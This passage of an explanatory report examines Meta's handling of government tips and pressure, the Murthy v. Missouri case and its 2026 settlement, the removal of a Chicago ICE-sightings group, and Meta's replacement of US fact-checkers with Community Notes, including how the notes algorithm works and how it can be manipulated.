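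The episode also does not show that the demotion changed the election. Mace cited a poll in which 17% of Biden voters in seven swing states said they would have voted differently had they known about the story. What people say after an election about how they might have voted is weak evidence, and the poll could not isolate the effect of Facebook's temporary demotion.

The same election also produced one of the best examples of a useful tip. US law enforcement told Meta about hostile activity elsewhere on the internet, and Meta then found and removed three covert networks, from Russia, Mexico and Iran, that targeted the United States. Unlike the warning about Burisma, those tips were about the people behind the operations.

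### The lawsuit and the pause in tips

Missouri and Louisiana sued the Biden administration in May 2022. Several individuals joined them, alleging that officials had induced platforms to suppress their posts about COVID-19, the laptop and the 2020 election. On 4 July 2023 Terry Doughty, a federal judge in Louisiana, barred several agencies and officials from pressing social media companies to remove protected speech. His order still allowed them to warn the companies about crimes, national security threats and foreign attempts to influence elections.

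In November 2023, Meta reported that in July the federal government had paused sharing information about foreign election interference threats. Lawfare cites an NBC report that at least two technology companies had not heard from the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force for months. Nathaniel Gleicher, Meta's head of security policy, said government tips had enabled the company to act quickly "a number of times", according to KEYT's *Meta identifies Chinese propaganda threat ahead of 2024 election*. CyberScoop reported that he would not discuss the government's motives for the pause.

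The order does not fully explain the pause, because the agencies stayed silent even after an appeals court put it on hold within two weeks and the Supreme Court suspended a narrower version that October. The agencies also faced Republican investigations in Congress. The Sun Journal lists both the investigations and the litigation as reasons the work against foreign interference was unravelling. Officials risked a subpoena or a lawsuit if they sent a tip, and few people would notice if they did not.

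The exceptions were also hard to apply. In the same report, Meta described a network of 4,789 Facebook accounts in China that posed as Americans and copied posts by politicians from both parties, including Congressman Jim Jordan. An official who flagged one of those posts for its wording could have been flagging the words of Jordan, who was investigating such requests.

Meta found that network and the other two new networks in the report through its own investigations. It could still detect foreign operations without US tips, though nobody knows how many it missed.

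In June 2024 the Supreme Court reversed the injunction in *Murthy v. Missouri* by a 6–3 vote. The majority held that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to bring a case, because they had not adequately shown that officials, rather than the platforms' own choices, had caused their harm. The Court did not decide whether the officials had broken the law. The three dissenters thought the plaintiffs had a strong case, and the Louisiana Attorney General has since quoted their description of the officials' conduct as "blatantly unconstitutional". In his letter two months later, Zuckerberg complained of pressure but insisted that the decisions were Meta's, which illustrates why causation is hard to prove.

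A month before *Murthy*, the Court distinguished persuasion from coercion in *NRA v. Vullo*, a case about a New York regulator who urged insurers to cut ties with the National Rifle Association. Officials may criticise speech and try to persuade a company not to carry it, but they may not threaten to use government power to punish or suppress it. To tell the difference, courts consider the official's tone and authority, whether the company perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences. Slavitt's remark about options could support a claim of coercion, but Psaki's statement about flagging posts would not be enough on its own. Zuckerberg's promise goes further than the law because it covers pressure that falls short of coercion.

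### A narrow settlement and fewer agencies

The Trump administration settled the Missouri case in March 2026. The *Consent Decree* prohibits the Surgeon General's office, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) from threatening to punish five platforms, including Facebook and Instagram, unless they suppress protected speech. The prohibition lasts ten years but protects only the plaintiffs' own posts. It does not bind the White House or the FBI, the two bodies Zuckerberg's letter mentions. Agencies may still give platforms "information that the companies are free to use as they wish". Doughty has approved the agreement, according to Particle News' *Judge approves 10-year decree curbing federal pressure on social media*.

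The parties agreed that nobody should treat the decree as an admission about the facts or the law, except where its text explicitly says so. Eric Schmitt, who brought the case as Missouri's attorney general and is now a senator, nevertheless presented it as a finding of guilt. His office's *Schmitt Celebrates Historic First Amendment Victory in Landmark Missouri V. Biden Case* (2026) said the settlement "concludes" that the government censored Americans.

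By then the government had resumed some of its tips, then dismantled much of the system for sending them. NBC News reported in March 2024 that the FBI was again sharing some information about foreign propaganda with technology companies. In February 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the Foreign Influence Task Force, and CISA put staff who had worked on election disinformation on leave. In April, the State Department closed its office that countered foreign information manipulation. In August, Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, announced plans to wind down the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which Brandt had once led.

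In December 2025 Meta still listed governments and law enforcement among the partners it shares "actionable signals" with. Those governments may be outside the US, so the listing does not show that US agencies still send Meta tips. In 2026 Meta described three networks that used AI heavily, and it had learned of them from other companies or its own investigators.

### Chicago, October 2025

In January 2025 Kassandra Rosado, who runs a small jewellery business in the Chicago area, created a Facebook group called "ICE Sightings – Chicagoland". Members posted where they had seen Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agents. The group stayed small until the government stepped up arrests in the city that September. It then grew to nearly 100,000 members, according to Rosado's *Verified Complaint for Civil Rights Violations* (2026), or to more than 80,000, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta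 Removes Facebook Group Sharing Location of ICE in Chicago* (2025).

On 14 October, Bondi announced on X that Facebook had removed the group "following outreach" from the Justice Department. She said people had used it to "dox and target" agents, that is, to expose their identities or whereabouts. Meta confirmed that the department had asked for the removal, according to the Associated Press' *Meta removes Facebook page that tracked ICE in Chicago* (2025), and said the group had violated its policies against coordinated harm.

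Rosado's complaint, a sworn filing that gives only her side, makes it hard to accept that Meta kept its promise. According to the filing, Facebook's moderators had removed only five posts out of thousands, and Facebook had told her that such violations by members "don't hurt your group". Meta could argue that an official's complaint does not make it wrong to enforce the rules against a group that breaks them, and that posts about agents' locations could endanger the agents. But Meta's statement did not identify any posts that justified removing the whole group.

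Officials had also been threatening prosecutions. In July 2025 Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem said of a CNN report on ICEBlock, an app for reporting agents' locations, that her department was working with the Justice Department "to see if we can prosecute them". That was more explicit than anything in Zuckerberg's letter. Yet Meta, which regretted not being more outspoken in 2021, responded to the Chicago request by citing its policies, so on the public evidence it did not keep its promise.

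The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) sued Bondi and Noem in February 2026 on behalf of Rosado and the company behind Eyes Up, an app for storing videos of ICE operations that Apple had removed. Judge Jorge Alonso's *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* barred officials from demanding or pressing for the group's suppression, an order that requires finding that the plaintiffs are likely to win. In May, the Justice Department (2026) settled a separate lawsuit over Biden-era pressure, declaring that "unlawful government coercion of social media companies has no place in our country". In June, the administration asked Alonso to dismiss FIRE's lawsuit, according to MediaPost's *Trump Admin To Judge* (2026). In November, it agreed to a permanent injunction, according to FIRE's *VICTORY*.

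The injunction binds officials but not Meta, which was not a party to the case. It also does not show what the Justice Department told the company. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which represents ICEBlock's creator in a similar case against the government, is also suing for officials' communications with Apple, Google and Meta. Those messages could show whether the department sent Meta a list of violations or a threat.

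### Can tips be kept apart from pressure?

People who want agencies to stop sending tips can make a good case without assuming that anyone intends to censor. In the laptop case, the FBI may have warned Meta in good faith, but Meta still demoted an article that was not Russian disinformation. A company usually cannot verify secret intelligence, and it has reasons to please a government that can prosecute it. Foreign operators also copy domestic arguments, so an official can sincerely mistake an American's opinion for Russian or Chinese propaganda.

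Defenders of tips reply that some operations leave few traces on Meta's apps until they are well under way. Intelligence agencies can intercept messages and recruit informants, which Meta cannot do. Meta considers outside information particularly important against sophisticated operators who coordinate outside its apps, and the 2020 takedowns support that view. Ending tips also does little to prevent pressure over lawful speech. Eight months after Bondi disbanded the task force that sent leads about foreign networks, her department asked Meta to remove a group in Chicago.

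Disclosure rules might preserve the tips while exposing the pressure. In June 2026 Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would let people sue federal agencies and officials for coercing platforms, even if the attempt failed. This would address the problem in *Murthy*, where the plaintiffs had to prove that the pressure had worked. The Senate Commerce Committee's *The JAWBONE Act* (2026) explains that plaintiffs could win damages, which would let a case continue after an official left office. Civil liberties groups including FIRE and the ACLU support the bill, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Knight Institute Endorses Bipartisan Bill to Protect Against Government Jawboning*.

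The bill would also require agencies to log their communications with companies about the companies' expression. The Cato Institute explains that the White House's science office would publish a description of each communication, including any request for action. The office could withhold classified information from the public, but leaders of two congressional committees would see the full records. Cato would prefer to let the public read the actual messages.

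With such a log, readers could tell a list of suspected Russian accounts from a request to remove jokes about vaccines. It would work less well for a warning like the FBI's in 2020, which might be classified and might not mention any post. The bill could also discourage useful tips, because the government would have to prove that an exception applied. In 2023 agencies stopped sending tips even though a court order expressly allowed them, and the prospect of paying damages could make agencies even more cautious.

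Disclosure was also of limited use in the Chicago case, because Bondi publicised the request herself. The right to sue mattered more there. Meta could still make future requests easier to judge, without waiting for Congress, by publishing whether each government request concerned fake accounts or lawful posts, which rule Meta applied and whether it refused.

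## The end of US fact-checking and what replaced it

The fact-checkers that Meta dropped in 2025 were private organisations, some of them newsrooms, that Meta paid for their work. They had no power to regulate or prosecute Meta, so dropping them was different from refusing a government's demand, although it came less than five months after Zuckerberg's letter to Jordan.

### How fact-checking worked

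Meta launched its fact-checking programme in 2016 and still runs it outside the United States. Meta queues posts that may be false, and partner organisations choose which ones to check. Every partner needs certification from the International Fact-Checking Network, a professional body. LatamChequea (2026), a network of 47 Latin American fact-checking organisations, explains that the partner compares a post with the evidence and rates it, and Meta then decides what to do. Meta can add context to the post, show it to fewer people and notify those who shared it.

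A rating of "false", "altered" or "partly false" can also lead Meta to stop recommending a post or to reject it as an ad. The Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its content decisions, describes these rules in *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, an advisory opinion from March 2026. Meta exempts opinions and politicians' speech from fact-checking, and users can appeal a rating.

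Derechos Digitales' *Comentarios a Consejo Asesor de Contenido de Meta sobre notas comunitarias* (2025) stresses that the fact-checkers never removed posts or punished accounts, though Meta did demote posts based on their ratings. Once a partner had debunked a claim, Meta's software could also find copies and label them without another review. According to Mündges's *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (2026), Meta put fact-check labels on 49.34 million items in the EU in 2025. However, the Board had found earlier that partners never reviewed the overwhelming majority of the posts in their queues.

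### The January announcement

On 7 January 2025, less than two weeks before Donald Trump returned to office, Zuckerberg said in a video that Meta would "get rid of fact-checkers", starting in the United States. Fox News reported that he also promised to simplify the company's policies and reduce mistakes. Meta would stop scanning most new posts for violations and rely more on users to report them, according to Platformer's *How Meta's take on Community Notes misses the mark*.

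Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, argued that expert fact-checkers had their own biases and that too much content was being checked, according to PBS. Two months later, Meta's *Testing Begins for Community Notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads* (2025) also said that bias had affected what some partners chose to check and how, but it gave no figures. The concern is reasonable in principle, because a small team that picks a few posts from a very long queue can favour one side even if all its ratings are correct.

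LatamChequea replied the next day that fact-checking is not censorship. ABC News' *Meta to start testing crowd-sourced fact-checking, based on X example, next week* described media experts as "aghast". Trump and his allies said they were pleased. Meta's executives had been trying to repair relations with conservatives since the election, according to *Meta to End Fact-Checking Program in Shift Ahead of Trump Term* (Isaac and Schleifer, 2025).

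Platformer attributes the change to Zuckerberg's fear of retribution from Trump and his frustration with high error rates. If he acted out of fear, Meta changed how it treats lawful posts to satisfy an incoming government, months after he had promised to resist pressure from any administration. The evidence for this is circumstantial, mostly the timing and the executives' efforts to win over conservatives, whereas the 2021 emails recorded officials' actual complaints.

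### One removal in ten

In December 2025 Meta published its first worldwide figures on mistaken removals. In the third quarter of that year, more than 90% of its removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct, so roughly one in ten was an error. Meta removed less than 1% of all content, so mistaken removals made up less than 0.1% of content. But people produced hundreds of billions of posts and other items that quarter, and 0.1% of that would be at least 200 million.

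These figures support Zuckerberg's complaint that Meta removed a lot of content by mistake, but they are not evidence against the fact-checkers, who did not remove content. They also cannot show how much the January changes helped, because Meta had not published the same measure before. In March 2026, Meta reported that its error rate had stayed about the same in the fourth quarter, except for a very brief period when a bug more than doubled wrongful removals.

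### How a note gets published

Community Notes first appeared on Meta's apps on 7 April 2025, the day the company stopped adding fact-check labels in the United States. Anyone over 18 can apply to contribute if their account is in good standing, is more than six months old, and has either a verified phone number or two-factor authentication.

Meta's *Community Notes*, last updated in September 2026, describes how a contributor writes up to 500 characters about a public post and links to a source. Other contributors rate the note "helpful" or "not helpful", though a person's ratings count only once they have submitted ten. The note appears under the post when enough contributors who usually disagree find it helpful. Further ratings can take it down during the next two weeks. The post's author can ask for a review by different contributors but cannot remove the note.

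Notes can cover opinions and politicians' posts, which fact-checkers were not allowed to check. They cannot appear on ads, and they do not reduce a post's reach.

Meta built its rating system on an algorithm published by X. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, describe its central formula:

*predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)*

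A "helpful" rating counts as 1 and a "not helpful" rating as 0. The algorithm uses only data on who gave which rating. It searches for the values that best reproduce those ratings, attributing as much as it can to viewpoint before it raises a note's helpfulness score. Raters who keep disagreeing end up with viewpoint scores of opposite sign. Under X's basic rule, a note appears if its helpfulness score is above 0.4 and its viewpoint score is between −0.5 and 0.5.

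Suppose that 90 raters belong to camp A, with a viewpoint of +1, and 10 belong to camp B, with a viewpoint of −1. The overall average is 0.2, and no rater is unusually lenient or strict. The raters consider two notes.

| | "Helpful" in camp A | "Helpful" in camp B | Total | Helpfulness | Note's viewpoint | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note 1 | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90 | 0.3 | 0.5 | No |
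| Note 2 | 81 of 90 | 7 of 10 | 88 | 0.6 | 0.1 | Yes |

Note 1's ratings average 1 in camp A and 0 in camp B. The midpoint is 0.5, and subtracting the overall average of 0.2 leaves a helpfulness of 0.3. The note's viewpoint is half the gap between the camps, or 0.5. The formula predicts 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 for camp A and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0 for camp B, which matches the ratings. Note 2's ratings average 0.9 and 0.7, so its helpfulness is 0.6 and its viewpoint is 0.1. Note 1 has more votes, but only Note 2 appears. The real algorithm estimates all the values together and penalises large ones, so its results are less tidy.

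The score measures agreement across camps, not accuracy, so Note 1 could be entirely correct. The camps also need not be political. An expert who advised the Oversight Board noted that if contributors in some country split mainly over a football star, the algorithm would learn that division and look for notes that bridge it. In *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) identify another weakness: the model gives all raters equal influence once it has accounted for ideology.

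It is unclear whether Meta still uses X's formula unchanged. In 2025 Meta called the algorithm a starting point that it might adjust. It later told the Board that it combines separate measures of "helpfulness" and "consensus" into one score, but would not give an exact threshold. As of March 2026, the Board had seen nothing to suggest that Meta's version differed substantially from X's. Some of the surrounding rules differ. X has a third rating, "somewhat helpful", and allows AI programs to write notes. Eight of these programs wrote 50.3% of the notes visible on X in the first three weeks of May 2026, according to a count by the publication Indicator that Mündges cites. Meta requires a human to submit each note, though that person may use AI to help write it.

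### Do notes work as well as fact-checks?

In their review of earlier research, Truong and colleagues report that professional fact-checks and labels reduce the spread of false information and make people's beliefs more accurate. Part of the case for notes is trust, as studies that the Oversight Board reviewed suggest that people see notes as more legitimate than generic warning labels and understand them better. Notes can also slow a post's spread. Researchers have estimated this effect by comparing a post's views after it gets a note with the views of a blend of similar posts without notes. Some studies found substantial reductions, but others concluded that notes arrive too late to have much effect in the early stage, when a post spreads fastest.

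Most of the evidence comes from X, which publishes few of the notes people submit. Between January 2021 and January 2025, it published 8.3% of them, after an average delay of 26 hours. Another study cited by the Board found that notes appeared an average of 65.7 hours after the original post. A third found that when someone had proposed an accurate note on a misleading post, users never saw the note in 74% of cases. During the 2024 riots that followed the Southport stabbings in Britain, five prominent accounts that spread false information shared 1,060 posts on X, one of which received a note.

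Truong and colleagues ran X's code on simulated ratings to find out how many helpful notes it withholds. When 2,000 honest raters each rated all 2,000 notes, the algorithm withheld only 1.3% of the helpful ones. When each note received about as few ratings as notes do on X, it withheld more than 40% of them under every set of conditions tested. A shortage of ratings therefore seems to cause much of the problem, and Meta could ease it by recruiting more active raters. But the result depends on the simulation's assumptions, and Meta has not released the data needed to repeat the test on its own system.

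In September 2025 Meta reported that about 70,000 contributors had written 15,000 notes and that about 6% of them, or roughly 900, had been published. A year later it reported more than 1.4 million contributors and more than 50,000 notes, according to the Buenos Aires Times' *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America* (2026). More than 200 million people in the United States saw a note in July 2026. Mündges treats all 50,000 notes as published. If Meta instead counted every note written, as it did in 2025, and still published 6% of them, only about 3,000 would have appeared. Meta has told the Board the average time notes take to reach consensus, but only in confidence.

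Mündges compares the 50,000 notes with the 49.34 million labelled items in the EU. The gap is large, but this comparison exaggerates it because the first figure counts notes and the second counts every labelled post, including copies. He says the difference arises because each copy of a post needs its own note. But Meta's current rules also allow a note to go on identical or nearly identical posts in the same app if enough contributors agree. Meta says it now labels twice as many US posts a day with notes as it did with fact-checks.

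A more useful test is whether notes reach the posts that fact-checkers would have rated. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, looked at posts that AFP's US bureau had fact-checked since April 2025. Only 3.0% of those on Instagram had a note, compared with 20.5% of those on X. The Instagram posts without notes included false claims about children's vaccines and about voter fraud in New York's mayoral election. The sample is one news agency's selection, so it does not measure how much false content notes cover overall. The result is compatible with Meta's claim about volume, since contributors may be writing about other things. Meta replied that its programme is younger than X's and needs time.

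### Outside the United States

Fact-checking continues in other countries, but its future is uncertain. Meta renewed its partners' contracts for 2026 for less money, according to media reports cited by the Oversight Board. On 9 September 2026, Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America, where 14 organisations take part in the fact-checking programme. Contributors can sign up, but the public can't see their notes, and fact-checking continues during the test. If Meta decides the notes work well enough, it will start publishing them and move away from fact-checking. It has set no date for this and announced no changes for other countries.

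In 2025, Meta asked the Board which countries to leave out of an expansion of notes, but not whether to keep fact-checking. In its March 2026 opinion, the Board advised against introducing notes in countries in crisis or protracted conflict. It also advised leaving out, at least at first, repressive countries and those with a history of large disinformation networks or persistent obstacles to internet access. For repressive countries, it wanted proof that Meta could protect contributors' identities. It asked Meta to report every six months on the criteria it was using.

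Meta's June 2026 response, *Community Notes PAO*, lists that recommendation as "implementing in part". Meta promised to consider the Board's criteria but did not commit to excluding any country.

The day after the Latin American test began, the Oversight Board (2026) said that some of the 16 countries had the risk factors it had warned about, but it did not say which countries. It had not yet received the first report on Meta's criteria. It also urged Meta not to treat notes as a direct replacement for fact-checking, partly because notes often rely on fact-checkers' work. One study found that fact-checking organisations are the third most cited source in notes on X. Cutting fact-checkers' funding could therefore weaken notes as well.

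The test does not yet go against the Board's advice about where to publish notes. But contributors may be at risk before any note appears, because signing up and rating already create records that a repressive government could seek. In November, fact-checkers from 20 countries asked platforms, governments and funders to protect reliable information in Latin America (Verificado, 2026).

Users abroad cannot see notes that Americans write, and Mündges says Meta discourages fact-checkers from labelling posts by publishers outside their own country. A false story from an American publisher can therefore reach readers in Europe without a note or a fact-checker's label.

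### What changed for influence operations

Meta has continued to remove networks of fake accounts since January 2025. It also still removes false claims likely to contribute to imminent physical harm or interfere with political processes such as elections. The end of US fact-checking matters most when real people repeat an influence operation's claims.

Suppose a covert network posts an AI-generated video of a candidate, and thousands of Americans upload copies before Meta removes the network. The rule against false identity does not cover those copies, because the Americans posting them are not hiding who they are. Before April 2025, a fact-checker could have rated the video false, and Meta could have labelled and demoted the copies. Now, unless the video breaks another rule, the copies can get only a Community Note, which leaves their reach unchanged.

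In 2020, most of Rally Forge's audience saw its posts only after real users had shared them, which suggests that such sharing can matter more than the fake accounts themselves. Nobody has yet published comparable figures for the period since fact-checking ended. The loss of labels and demotion in the United States could increase the reach of influence operations, but this has not been established.

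Operators might also try to manipulate the notes. In the simulations by Truong and colleagues, a small minority of dishonest raters could keep helpful notes from appearing. Something similar may already have happened on X. The Telegram channel Shadow of Ezra asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note on one of its own X posts "not helpful". The note lost its "helpful" status after about 24 hours, Columbia Journalism Review reported. The timing suggests the campaign worked, though other users might have voted the note down anyway. Columbia's Tow Center found at least 20 other similar appeals by Shadow of Ezra and a second channel.

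No such manipulation has come to light on Meta's apps, and by March 2026 Meta had told the Board that it had detected no coordinated inauthentic behavior or gaming in Community Notes. Meta admits contributors gradually and at random, which makes it harder for a prepared group to join all at once. But outsiders cannot check Meta's claim without the ratings data, which the company had promised to publish but had not released when the Board wrote its opinion.

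If operators used fake accounts to rate notes, Meta could remove those accounts under its existing rule. Shadow of Ezra's subscribers pose a harder problem, because many of them were probably real people using their own accounts. Meta could discount their ratings or expel them from the programme, but it could not call them a covert network just because they voted together.
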